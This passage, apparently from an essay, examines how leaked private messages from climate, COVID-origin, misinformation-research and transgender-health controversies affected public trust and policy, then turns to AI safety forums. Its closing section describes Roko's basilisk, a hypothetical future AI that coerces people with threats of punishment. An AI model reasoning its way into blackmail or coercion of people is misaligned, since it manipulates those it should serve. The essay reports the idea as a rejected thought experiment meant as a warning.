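- Does the phrase keep its meaning in the full thread?
- Did the public statement omit a doubt, or a fact, that its readers needed?
- Did anyone break a rule?

A message can do badly on one question and well on another. Most people misread "hide the decline," but the graph's readers did lack a fact they needed. Jones's request that Mann delete emails looks no better in context. The COVID authors' messages are most damaging on the question of whether their paper left out doubts.

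The most quoted message in the Stanford case is an email that a student at the Virality Project sent to Twitter on 17 March 2021. It contains the phrase "True content which might promote vaccine hesitancy". Taibbi published part of the email as evidence that the project wanted Twitter to censor true stories. DiResta is a party to the dispute, but she has since published the whole exchange with screenshots of the originals.

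In the full email, the student listed five kinds of content and asked which ones Twitter would like the project to tag in future. Bold type marked what Twitter was already receiving, which was only ordinary vaccine misinformation. The "true content" item covered stories of real side effects and news such as a country banning a vaccine. Twitter replied the next day that two other categories, repeat offenders and notable content on other platforms, were particularly relevant. The phrase therefore did not mean what Taibbi said it meant, because the student was not demanding that Twitter remove anything.

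Even read in full, the email is not harmless, though. Twitter replied that the project's reports gave it "actionable information regarding potential violations", so both sides knew that a tag could lead to enforcement. The student was offering to use the same channel to send posts that the project itself described as true.

In its public reply, a fact sheet of March 2023, Stanford said that the project had identified "several categories of allegations" and asked platforms which ones interested them. It also mentioned rumours whose truth nobody could yet determine. Both statements are accurate, but they omit that one category consisted largely of true stories, which was what people were arguing about. *Stanford Group Helped US Government Censor Covid Dissidents* (Gutentag and Lowenthal, 2023) accused the observatory of lying about its work on side effects. The student's exchange doesn't support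 that accusation, because the student never asked for a removal, but the fact sheet was evasive.

Nobody has shown that the email broke a rule. The First Amendment restrains the government, and a student at a private university may ask a company what it wants to read. Taibbi's accusation therefore fails, but the smaller criticism that the project offered to flag true stories is still valid. Stanford could have answered it by plainly acknowledging the offer and saying that Twitter had not taken it up.

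## How much trust was lost, among whom, and for how long?

About half of the Americans who followed the climate email story said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. Yet Stanford University surveys found that about as many Americans trusted scientists on the environment after the scandal as before it. Both results are probably right, because only about a quarter of adults followed the story, and many of those who lost trust had little to begin with.

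### What followers of the story said

For *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2012), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues surveyed 1,001 American adults online between Christmas Eve 2009 and early January 2010. Only 29 per cent said they had heard anything in the news about "controversial emails between climate scientists in England and the US". The researchers asked those who had followed the story at least a little whether it had changed their trust in climate scientists. Of these followers, 53 per cent said they had less trust (29 per cent much less and 24 per cent somewhat less), 43 per cent reported no change and 5 per cent said they had more. Forty-seven per cent of followers also said the stories had made them more certain that global warming was not happening.

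These figures come from about 236 people, so each could be off by six points. They also depend on people knowing what changed their minds. Someone who already distrusted climate scientists could easily tell a pollster that the emails were the reason.

The answers split sharply by politics. Among followers of the story, 80 per cent of conservatives said they had lost trust, compared with 9 per cent of liberals. In regression models by Leiserowitz and colleagues, sex, age, education, income and race together accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in loss of trust, while party and ideology accounted for 37 per cent. General attitudes to individualism and equality accounted for 47 per cent, with individualists the most likely to lose trust.

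The researchers compare the emails to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same ink blot. The comparison is fair, but it leaves open which side read the emails better. Jones had asked a colleague to delete messages about an IPCC report. A liberal who learned of this and trusted him as much as before may have been just as influenced by political loyalty as a conservative who decided that the whole field was corrupt.

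### From followers to everybody

A large effect among followers shrinks when we count everybody else. Of the 29 per cent who had heard of the emails, 84 per cent had followed the story at least a little, and 53 per cent of those lost trust:

0.29 × 0.84 × 0.53 ≈ 0.13

About 13 per cent of American adults said that the story had lowered their trust, and 11 or 12 per cent, depending on rounding, said that it had made them surer that warming was not happening. Many people presumably belong to both groups, but Leiserowitz and colleagues did not report how many.

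The result depends heavily on how many people had followed the story. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2009) gives a much higher figure from a survey of 1,000 adults on 1 and 2 December, in which 49 per cent said they had followed the news about the emails very or somewhat closely. If that figure were right, the 13 per cent would double. But Rasmussen first asked how closely people had followed the story, which invites people to claim some knowledge of it, while Leiserowitz and colleagues first asked whether they had heard of it. Rasmussen also asked how likely it was that some scientists had falsified data "to support their own theories and beliefs", and 59 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely. This question is a poor measure of trust in scientists generally, because it supplied a motive and asked only about "some" scientists.

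### The Stanford surveys

Jon Krosnick, who studies public opinion at Stanford, had asked Americans for several years how much they trusted what scientists say about the environment. They could answer "completely", "a lot", "a moderate amount", "a little" or "not at all", and he counted the first three as trust. *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real* (Shwartz, 2010) reported that 68 per cent trusted scientists in 2008 and 70 per cent in November 2009. Krosnick concluded that the scandal had "no meaningful impact on public confidence in climate scientists".

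He could not have known that from this poll. *The Associated Press-Stanford University Environment Poll* (2009) reports interviews with 1,005 adults from 17 to 29 November. The emails went online on 17 November and reached the newspapers on 20 November, so some people answered before the scandal began.

Krosnick's next survey was a much better test. Stanford University's *Global Warming Poll* (2010) covers 1,000 adults interviewed by telephone in the first week of June 2010, after six months of publicity and two of the British inquiries. Trust stood at 71 per cent. Interviewers asked the 32 per cent who remembered news about emails sent by climate scientists whether the emails indicated that the scientists should be trusted. Of all adults surveyed, 9 per cent said the emails indicated that the scientists should not be trusted, 9 per cent said they should be, and 12 per cent said the emails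 indicated nothing either way.

The two studies' results are close when both are measured as shares of all adults. The 9 per cent is already a share of all adults, but the 53 per cent who lost trust in the other study is a share of followers, which is 13 per cent of all adults. The questions also differed in severity, since a person can trust scientists somewhat less without thinking that they should not be trusted. Only 29 per cent of followers, or about 7 per cent of all adults, said that they had much less trust.

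Leiserowitz's and Krosnick's surveys still show different trends. In autumn 2008, Leiserowitz and colleagues asked 2,164 adults how far they trusted or distrusted scientists as a source of information on global warming. When they ran a similar survey at the turn of 2010, the share who trusted scientists somewhat or strongly had fallen by nine points, to 74 per cent. Their question offered no middle answer, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side. In the Stanford survey of June 2010, 40 of the 71 percentage points in Krosnick's total came from people who trusted scientists "a moderate amount". That total would not change if someone went from "a lot" to "a moderate amount", or from "a little" to "not at all", so it could miss much of the loss that followers reported.

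Trust may also have fallen briefly between his two surveys. ABC News' *Fewer, Still Most, Back Regulations on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) reports a poll of 1,003 adults on 10 to 13 December in which 56 per cent said they did not trust what scientists say about the environment, up from 49 per cent in summer 2008. All of the increase came from Republicans and people who leaned Republican. The New Republic's *Can climate polls tell us anything useful*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that 40 per cent had little or no faith in scientists on the subject. ABC must have drawn the line between trust and distrust in a different place from Krosnick, or asked a different question, because 49 per cent distrust in 2008 doesn't fit with the 68 per cent trust he found that year.

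The New Republic's figure is the easier one to compare with Krosnick's, and it implies that roughly 60 per cent had at least moderate trust, ten points fewer than in November. Leiserowitz and colleagues also report an 11-point drop between two polls that asked identical questions two weeks apart. The drop is too large to be sampling error alone, but different companies carried out the interviews, and their methods may explain some of it. This drop is the best evidence that the emails reduced trust in the whole population, and if they did, trust had recovered by June.

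### The recession, the weather and the new president

Belief in global warming was already falling before the emails were released. Moynihan, Langer and Craighill (2010), in *An End to a Means*, examined a poll of 1,001 adults that finished on 15 November 2009, two days before the release. The share who thought the world had probably been warming had dropped from 80 to 72 per cent since July 2008. They also cite the Pew Research Center, which found in October 2009 that the share who saw "solid evidence" of warming had fallen from 71 to 57 per cent in eighteen months. Leiserowitz and colleagues, using a different question, also recorded a fall from 71 to 57 per cent, but their second survey came after the release. Anyone who saw only that survey could easily have blamed the emails, although Pew had measured a fall of the same size before they came out.

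One explanation is the recession. American unemployment rose from 6.6 per cent in October 2008 to about 10 per cent. Psychologists have found that people who worry more about one danger tend to worry less about others, which may explain why fewer people called climate change urgent. It is less clear why unemployment would lead people to believe that the planet was not warming.

Krosnick favoured the weather as an explanation for the fall in belief in warming. The share of people who thought the previous three years had been warmer than earlier ones fell from 58 per cent in 2008 to 43 per cent in November 2009. He argued that people who didn't trust scientists relied on what they could see for themselves and concluded after some cool years that the warming had stopped. The 2008 interviews took place in summer, though, which may have raised that year's figure. Leiserowitz and colleagues point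 out that November 2009 was the third-warmest November on record in the United States, and that polls had shown belief falling since the spring. But their own interviews followed a cold, snowy December, so the weather may have influenced some of those answers.

Moynihan and colleagues offered a political explanation. President Bush had kept climate legislation off the agenda, but under President Obama it became a real prospect. People who disliked the proposed laws may have started telling pollsters that there was no warming to deal with. Belief in warming fell by 20 points among Republicans and by one point among Democrats, although both had lived through the same recession and the same winters. I think the political explanation fits the early fall best. It also suggests that many of the people the emails reached were already looking for a reason to reject the science.

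### Television weathercasters

In some groups, more than a small minority of people follow a scandal closely. *“Climategate” Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson, 2011) reports a survey, conducted in January and February 2010, of weathercasters who belonged to either of two professional associations. Of the 1,373 people invited, 571 completed at least part of the questionnaire. More than 80 per cent of these respondents had heard of the emails.

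Maibach and colleagues asked whether the stories had made people more or less certain that global warming was happening, in the same words that Leiserowitz and colleagues used with the public. Attentive weathercasters reacted much like attentive members of the public, but far more of them were paying attention:

| | Public | Weathercasters |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the story at least a little | 24% | 77% |
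| Followers who became surer that warming was not happening | 47% | 42% |
| The same people as a share of the whole group | 11% | 32% |

Weathercasters with the strictest certification in their field were about as likely as uncertified colleagues to say that the emails had increased their doubts. But 57 per cent of conservatives who had followed the story reported more doubt, compared with 15 per cent of liberals who had. Even among followers of the story who believed in global warming, a quarter said it had made them less sure.

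On a scale from one to four, weathercasters who had followed the story rated their trust in climate scientists at 2.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for the others. Maibach and colleagues admit that the distrust may have come first, since people who already disliked climate scientists had more reason to follow the story.

Polls of the general public can miss this kind of damage. Most Americans never read the emails, but many got their weather, and sometimes their science news, from a weathercaster who had followed the story. AI safety groups that mainly need to persuade legislators, officials and journalists should expect their audience to resemble the weathercasters more than the public.

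### How long the damage lasted

William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google search volume to measure public interest in the scandal, and found that heavy news coverage set off bursts of searching that faded quickly, according to Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014). They also found that people searched for "global warming hoax" more in the year before the emails than in the year after them.

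Goldsmith took this to suggest "no long-term change in the level of climate change skepticism". Search data can't establish that. Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* notes that, by the study's own account, it offers no insight into changes of opinion, and that someone who looks up an alleged hoax may want either proof or a rebuttal. People can also stop searching because they have made up their minds. The searches show how long the public was interested in the scandal, but not how long it reduced trust in the scientists.

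Krosnick's trust question is better suited to that, because pollsters kept using it. Legal Planet's *Attitudes toward climate change and environmental science* (2012) describes a similar poll from late 2012, in which about a third of the public trusted scientists a lot, a third a moderate amount, and a third a little or not at all. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, adds figures for 2006 and 2020.

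| Date | At least moderate trust in what scientists say about the environment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 72% | Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group |
| 2008 | 68% | Shwartz |
| November 2009 | 70% | Shwartz |
| December 2009 | about 60% | The New Republic |
| June 2010 | 71% | Stanford University |
| Late 2012 | about two-thirds | Legal Planet |
| 2020 | 74% | Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group |

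These numbers show little sign of the scandal except in December 2009. By June 2010, only 32 per cent of adults remembered hearing of the emails, and the Stanford group reports that 71 per cent of those people could not recall any details. Fewer than one adult in ten could therefore recall anything specific.

Trust recovered more slowly on the measure used by Leiserowitz and colleagues. In May 2011, 76 per cent of respondents trusted scientists as a source on global warming, two points more than just after the emails were released but well below the 2008 level. Belief in warming had regained about half of what it lost, reaching 64 per cent. The fall in trust on this question seems to have lasted at least eighteen months, but the recession and the fight over climate laws also continued during that time, and nobody can say how much of the fall the emails caused.

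A stable national average can also hide a widening political gap. In the ABC poll of December 2009, Democrats and people who leaned Democratic trusted environmental scientists by 59 per cent to 39, while Republicans and people who leaned Republican distrusted them by 75 to 22. The scandal gave people who distrusted the scientists something to quote for years afterwards, but it did not create this division.

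### Confidence in scientists since COVID-19

*Americans’ confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that most Americans still trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, but fewer do than before COVID-19. The fall has been much steeper among Republicans than among Democrats.

Much of the fall in trust had already happened by the end of 2021, so most of the messages behind the "Proximal Origin" paper came out too late to have caused it. The first emails were published in 2021, but the authors' Slack messages came out in 2023 and 2026. In 2021 Americans were also arguing about masks, closed schools and compulsory vaccination, each of which directly affected far more people than a dispute about a furin site. Pew's question is also about scientists in general, so a person who has lost all faith in Andersen or Fauci may still answer it favourably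 with their own doctor or a cancer researcher in mind.

The arithmetic from 2009 gives a rough idea of how many people would have had to follow the COVID-19 story for it to lower national confidence by ten points. If half of the people who followed the released messages lost trust because of them, a fifth of all adults would have had to follow the story, and everyone who lost trust would have had to go from confidence to no confidence. People who already lacked confidence could not add to the fall, however angry the messages made them. That doesn't rule out an effect, particularly among Republicans who followed the hearings. To find one, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people about their confidence in scientists before and after a release, and whether they had heard of it.

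### What an experiment could settle

The studies of the climate emails were surveys, which cannot separate the effect of reading about the emails from differences in who chose to read about them. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to see a few notorious phrases, the full exchanges, or nothing, then measuring their trust immediately and again some months later. Comparing the first two groups would show how much more quote mining damages trust than the full exchanges do. The later measurement would show whether the effect lasts.

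Such an experiment would need careful wording, as the November 2009 Associated Press-Stanford poll shows. The pollsters gave random halves of the sample slightly different descriptions of a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit greenhouse gases. Among respondents told that companies short of permits could buy more or pay for cuts elsewhere, 58 per cent favoured the scheme, compared with 50 per cent of those not told this. That difference is about as large as most of the changes in trust attributed to the emails.

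The closest experimental evidence on admitting faults comes from the hypocrisy studies by Jordan, Sommers and colleagues. Participants judged people who condemned a behaviour but admitted to it no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. If this also applies to researchers' doubts, the public should more readily forgive a doubt that a scientist volunteers than one that a senator finds on Slack. But admitting to illegal downloads, one of the behaviours studied, is very different from admitting that a paper's argument has weakened, and the participants had no political stake in the people they were judging.

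Open disagreement among scientists could reduce public support for a policy, which would give them a reason to keep their arguments private. In the December 2009 poll, 84 per cent of people who thought scientists agreed about global warming supported limits on greenhouse gases, compared with 54 per cent of those who saw a lot of disagreement. But Moynihan and colleagues give grounds for doubting that perceived disagreement lowers support, because people who dislike a policy may say that scientists disagree in order to justify opposing it. If so, hiding the arguments would win over few opponents, and it would widen the gap between what scientists say in private and in public, which somebody could later expose.

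## Did exposure change policy or scientific practice?

Opponents of climate regulation cited the 2009 emails for years, but it is hard to find a policy that changed because of them. The emails more clearly affected how climate scientists share their data. To tell whether exposure caused a change or was only cited to justify it, we need to know what was already under way before the messages came out and what reasons the decision-makers gave.

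### The Copenhagen summit

The claim that the emails wrecked the Copenhagen climate summit rests mostly on timing. The summit opened on 7 December 2009, soon after the release. Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator, Mohammad al-Sabban, had predicted the emails would have a huge effect on the talks, and his delegation raised them at the opening session. The summit ended without a binding treaty.

But leaders had already given up on reaching a binding treaty at Copenhagen. On 15 November, two days before the emails were released, Barack Obama and other leaders meeting in Singapore backed a Danish plan to settle for a political agreement and leave the legal text for later. At the summit, governments fought over how much rich countries would cut and pay, and whether China would let outsiders check its emissions. Obama could promise little because the Senate had not passed a climate bill. The resulting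 accord accepted the scientific view that warming should stay below 2 degrees, which suggests the emails had not shaken governments' faith in the science. Saudi Arabia had been resisting emission limits for nearly two decades, so the emails gave it another argument but did not change its position.

The case for an effect is stronger in the US Senate, where leaders abandoned the climate bill in July 2010. Republican senators quoted the emails, but the bill's supporters also faced a recession and a rule that in practice required 60 votes, and they had lost a seat that January. The emails may have made it a little easier to vote no, though nobody has shown that they changed a vote.

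### Petitions, subpoenas and lawsuits

On the day the summit opened, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" gave the agency its legal basis for regulating emissions from cars and, later, power stations. Business groups, a coal company, and states including Virginia and Texas filed ten petitions asking the EPA to reconsider. They argued that the agency had relied on the IPCC, and that the emails showed the IPCC's science was unreliable.

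EPA reviewed the emails itself and refused the petitions in July 2010. A reader's comment under RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain* (2026) quotes EPA's explanation that the British and American inquiries had reached conclusions "in line with" its own. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld both the finding and EPA's refusal to reopen it. EPA spent months dealing with the emails, but the finding remained unchanged until 2026.

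In April 2010, Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, used a law against defrauding taxpayers to demand Michael Mann's research grant records and years of his correspondence from the University of Virginia, where Mann had worked until 2005. Cuccinelli cited the climate emails as a reason to suspect fraud. A judge threw out the demand that August because Cuccinelli had not explained what the alleged fraud was, and in 2012 Virginia's Supreme Court held that the law did not let him make such demands of a state university. The university had spent over half a million dollars on lawyers. Exposure of the emails helped cause the demand, since Cuccinelli would have had very little to cite without them.

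A private group then requested Mann's emails under Virginia's freedom-of-information law and lost in 2014, when the same court let the university withhold unpublished research records. The group had more success in Arizona. Weather Underground's *Court Forces University Arizona Release Climate Scientists Traditionally Confidential Emails* reports that a court there ordered the release of 13 years of correspondence by two climate scientists, Jonathan Overpeck and Malcolm Hughes. The protection of a state-employed scientist's emails can therefore vary by state.

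Litigation over the accusations against Mann continued long after political attention had faded. In 2024 a jury found that two writers had defamed him in 2012 blog posts accusing him of misconduct. It ordered one of them to pay $1 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $5,000 in 2025.

### Reforms in climate science

In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The immediate cause was an error in the IPCC's 2007 report, which said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The error had made headlines that January. The council recommended a standing executive committee, a policy on conflicts of interest, and stricter handling of reviewers' comments and unpublished sources. The IPCC adopted much of this in 2011. The emails added to the pressure, and the advice on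 reviewers' comments is relevant to the quarrels over the separate chapters that Jones and Briffa worked on. But the glacier error would probably have led to a review without the emails. Raman and Pearce note that the main structure of the IPCC's reports has not changed.

The wider release of temperature data owes more to the scandal. In December 2009 the Met Office, Britain's weather service, published readings from more than 1,500 stations. The University of East Anglia withheld the full set for longer, arguing that agreements with foreign weather services prevented it from sharing their readings. In June 2011 the information commissioner ordered it to give an Oxford physicist the data it had already sent to a colleague in the United States. A month later the university published records from 5,113 stations, holding back 19 in Poland, which had refused permission. The physicist had made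 his request before the hack, so he might have won without it. But after a year of public criticism for secrecy, the university had much less reason to keep refusing.

Britain also made it easier to withhold unfinished research. In 2014 Parliament added an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act for research that is still in progress and intended for publication, if early release would do harm and the public interest favours waiting. Universities had lobbied for this, pointing out that Scotland already had such a rule and that a tobacco company had asked the University of Stirling for its data on teenage smoking. The climate requests were part of the background, but the exemption would have helped Jones little, because David Holland wanted correspondence about a report the IPCC had published a year earlier, and requests for environmental information come under separate regulations that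 already had an exception for unfinished material.

### Did the affair open climate science to useful scrutiny?

Raman and Pearce reviewed 184 articles, reports, blog posts and broadcasts from the decade after the release. They argue that the emails could become a scandal only because both sides treated settled science as the foundation of climate policy. If policy follows directly from scientific agreement, anything that unsettles that agreement threatens the policy, and scientists have a reason to protect their existing claims when they ought to be testing them. Some scientists resisted this pressure. In the emails, Tom Wigley, a former director of the East Anglia unit, and Stephen Schneider of Stanford both argued for disclosing data, though Schneider opposed disclosing personal computer code.

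People who called for openness after the scandal meant different things by it. Russell's team and the Royal Society wanted scientists to publish their datasets. The climate researcher Mike Hulme and the philosopher Jerome Ravetz wanted the public to help check the work, which they called "extended peer review". Others thought most people would never check a dataset and instead needed a more truthful account of how scientists behave. Raman and Pearce sympathise most with the last two views. They see a "cosmopolitan moment", a chance for the public to become comfortable with disagreement and ambiguity in expert knowledge while still reasoning together about what to do.

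In one example of outside scrutiny, Nicholas Lewis, a critic of mainstream estimates of warming, found fault with a *Nature* paper on how much heat the oceans had absorbed. He published his criticism on Judith Curry's blog in 2018, and the journal retracted the paper in 2019. An ethnographic study of tree-ring researchers reports that one of them regarded the sceptical blogger Andrew Montford as a "civil skeptic", while the community shut out Mann for "uncivil scepticism". Some scientists began to argue with sceptics in public. Tamsin Edwards started a blog called All Models Are Wrong, and some colleagues criticised her because they feared that talk of uncertainty would be misused.

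It is less clear that the emails caused this. Lewis needed only the published paper to find its errors, and scientists in many fields took up blogging at about the same time. Raman and Pearce accept that their examples may be a minority and that the legacy is mixed, since some environmental communication agencies still use consensus as a central message. But the scandal probably made it harder to defend Jones's old reason for refusing to share data, which was that the person asking wanted to find something wrong with it.

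### Funding and rules for virus research

The US government has cut off federal funding to two organisations at the centre of the argument about the origin of COVID-19, but its stated reasons came from grant records, not from the messages behind the *Nature Medicine* paper. The National Institutes of Health first cancelled EcoHealth Alliance's bat coronavirus grant in April 2020, a year before any of those messages were published. In September 2023 the health department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years because it would not hand over laboratory records. The department suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025, citing a late report and poor monitoring of the experiments in Wuhan.

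Work on the rules for risky experiments also began before the House released the authors' Slack messages. In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy on research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The policy grew out of a review the government requested from its biosecurity advisers early in 2020. They published their recommendations in March 2023, four months before the messages came out.

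In May 2025, President Trump went further and ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more infectious or deadly) in China and some other countries. He also told officials to replace the 2024 policy. In the order, he blames weak oversight and does not mention the messages. But less than three weeks earlier, the White House had turned the government's COVID-19 information site into a page promoting the laboratory-leak theory, where it accused Fauci of having prompted the paper. The messages were evidently part of the administration's political case, although it could give its legal reasons without them. They also support Senator Rand Paul's argument that virologists cannot be left to police themselves. He wants an independent board with the power to block risky federal grants.

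### The Climate Working Group

In January 2026, private emails from critics of mainstream climate science also became public. In early 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen five researchers to write a report on greenhouse gases: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. McKitrick had co-written one of the papers that Jones wanted to keep out of the IPCC report. In *On the credibility of climate research*, Curry (2009) had responded to the earlier emails by calling for enforced standards on data and criticising the "tribalism" of climate scientists who treated outsiders as inferior.

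The department published the group's 141-page report in late July 2025. The report played down the dangers of warming, and EPA used it to support a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. On 12 August the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires the government's outside advisory panels to have a balanced membership, meet in public and open their records. The department disbanded the group in September, but Judge William Young still ordered it to release the records.

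The environmental groups published the first emails on 22 January 2026 (Bravender, 2026, *Green group releases trove of Trump climate emails*). In April 2025, Travis Fisher, who coordinated the work, had written to the researchers from a personal account. He told them that their "exact charge" was to update the science as it applied to the endangerment finding, and that EPA wanted the document to be "D.O.E.-branded" (Friedman, 2026, *A Secret Panel To Question Climate Science Was Unlawful, Judge Rules*). EPA later told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*). Both statements could be literally true if EPA dealt only with Fisher and his colleagues at the Energy Department, but the denial would still give a false impression of how the report came about.

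Several of the messages are about who might read them. In an email posted by the Environmental Defense Fund, Fisher warned that outsiders could easily obtain anything sent to his official address. On 4 August Koonin urged the others to keep most emails among the authors, because messages to the department were subject to information requests. He also asked whether Spencer had a Gmail address they could use instead of his university address, according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

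RealClimate treats this as a conspiracy to avoid the law. Koonin explained that he didn't think the group had written anything "untoward", but that hostile readers might twist it, a fear Jones and Mann would recognise. He made an exception for matters that directly involved the department, but it was narrower than it sounds, since the group existed to write a report for the department. People on both sides of these disputes have tried to keep their messages off the public record. Rambaut had given his co-authors similar advice about COVID-19 in 2021, and David Morens, an adviser to Fauci, had also preferred Gmail because of information requests.

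RealClimate also mocks a passage in which McKitrick imagined the National Academies calling the report "biased and incomplete". The blog acknowledges that he was imagining their response before adding "Yup", so the passage is not an admission by him. The internal reviews are better evidence against the report. E&E News' *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* describes criticism from the department's own scientists, which RealClimate says led only to trivial edits.

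Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the emails showed that EPA had "conspired in secret with a group of climate deniers" to justify a repeal it had already decided on (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham*, 2026). A spokesman for Wright replied that activists were trying to silence scientists who had pointed out that the science was unsettled. Pielke had already made the best case for the group in *DOE Climate Working Group RIP*, published in September 2025, before the emails came out. He conceded that the plaintiffs were right about procedure and blamed sloppy paperwork, but argued that the procedural failures had no bearing on the report's quality. He added that other agencies get around the same law, citing the National Climate Assessment, the government's regular report on the effects of warming.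 The emails weaken his paperwork explanation because they show people who knew their correspondence might become public and tried to prevent it.

On 30 January Young declared that the department had broken the law. He had already ruled in September 2025, months before the emails were released, that the group was not exempt, and the department did not deny that it had held no open meetings, so the emails were not the main reason for his decision. TribLive's *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* reports at least 18 secret meetings. The judgment was narrower than Lofgren's accusation. It left the report in place, and the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* notes that Young dismissed EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence that it had broken this law.

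EPA repealed the endangerment finding two weeks later but dropped the report, citing "concerns raised by some commenters" in a footnote. Those comments included the emails, which the Environmental Defense Fund had filed with EPA on 21 January, as Bloomberg Law's *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule* (2026) reports. Commenters had also sent much longer objections to the science. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler had led a rebuttal by 85 researchers, and the National Academies had concluded that the evidence of harm was stronger than in 2009. Dessler told Inside Climate News that the administration probably left the report out because it "couldn't defend it in court". That seems right, and the emails would have made it even harder to defend. But EPA still went ahead with the repeal by arguing that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over greenhouse gases from cars,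 and the emails had no bearing on that argument.

The change may still matter in court. When EPA dropped the report, after public comment had closed, it also replaced an analysis meant to show that regulating cars would be futile. In July 2026 about 20 states, along with several cities and campaign groups, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to pause the case while EPA redid this work. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their motion, which cites the working group's violation of transparency laws. Menton supports the repeal and calls the reason for delay "beyond trivial". The emails also led to a separate lawsuit, a March 2026 complaint listed in the Climate Litigation Database, which asks a court to make the department recover official records from its staff's personal accounts.

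### The transgender health association

The World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) publishes treatment guidelines that clinicians and insurers use in many countries. Its private discussions became public twice in 2024, and in this case conservatives used them most.

In March, Environmental Progress, an organisation founded by the Twitter Files journalist Michael Shellenberger, published leaked posts from WPATH's members-only forum and a video of a 2022 panel. In the posts, clinicians asked one another about hard cases, such as patients with severe mental illness. In the video, a doctor compared discussing fertility with a 14-year-old to talking to a blank wall. Environmental Progress argued in an accompanying report that members knew some patients could not give informed consent. WPATH's president, Marci Bowers, defended its work as based on evidence, and its supporters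 saw the discussions as a normal use of a doctors' forum. That view is reasonable for most of the posts, since asking colleagues for advice is a sign of care. The remark about fertility is harder to defend, because consent to treatment that may cause infertility depends on the patient understanding that risk.

The second release came from legal discovery. Families were challenging an Alabama law that banned puberty blockers and hormones for minors, and the state demanded WPATH's internal records to defend the law. Emails unsealed in June showed that staff of Rachel Levine, a senior US health official, had urged WPATH to remove minimum ages for treatment from its 2022 guidelines because they feared the ages would provoke restrictive laws, and WPATH removed them. Other emails showed that WPATH had required researchers at Johns Hopkins University to get its approval before publishing evidence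 reviews it had paid for. Alabama called this politics disguised as medicine. Supporters of the treatment answered that age limits are a crude substitute for assessing each patient, and that lines picked from a huge archive are weak evidence of whether the treatment works. Both replies are reasonable, but a clinician reading the published guidelines could not have known that political worries had influenced them.

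Publication of the emails prompted the Biden White House to say within days that gender-related surgery should be limited to adults, a position it had not previously stated so plainly. Alabama had already passed its ban on gender-related medical treatment for minors in 2022 and Tennessee in 2023, and more than 20 states had similar laws before the forum posts leaked. Alabama put the emails before the US Supreme Court in the challenge to Tennessee's ban, and in June 2025 the court upheld that law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the law drew lines by age and medical use, so judges should defer to the legislature. Only Justice Clarence Thomas relied heavily on the WPATH documents, arguing in a separate opinion that they gave courts a reason not to defer to medical associations.

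The US health department also drew on the unsealed emails in a May 2025 review that criticised how WPATH wrote its guidelines. In the order that commissioned the review that January, Trump had already told federal agencies to stop relying on the guidelines.

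## How have radical ideas on AI safety forums been reported?

The writing that has most embarrassed the AI safety community was already public, on open forums, in an old mailing-list archive and, in one case, in *Time* magazine. But many outsiders read versions that left out a disclaimer, the mention of a treaty or the point of the argument. Hostile readers caused some of these distortions, and the community caused others. In a few cases, the writing was embarrassing even when reported accurately.

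Most of the disputes involve Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. He has argued for more than twenty years that an AI far more intelligent than people could kill everyone.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko asked readers to imagine a benevolent and immensely powerful future AI. Because it could do so much good, it would want people to have built it as early as possible. It might therefore have a policy of punishing anyone who had known about the dangers facing humanity but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people give more now. The threat would work best on people who had thought about it, so reading the argument would put them at risk. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with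 a glance.

One objection is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone, because by then people would already have given or not given. Roko's answer drew on Yudkowsky's own work. Suppose two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Standard theory advises defecting, because it pays more whatever the other player does. But a player facing an exact copy of herself knows that both will make the same choice, so cooperating earns her $10 instead of $1. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory of rational choice under which players who understand each other's reasoning this well would cooperate without communicating. Roko applied this theory to threats from an AI that did not exist yet.

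According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on LessWrong's own wiki, other members generally rejected the argument. Even under Yudkowsky's theory, a blackmailer would do best by making people believe its threat and then not carrying it out. Roko meant the argument as a warning that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky then favoured, because it might blackmail people in this way.

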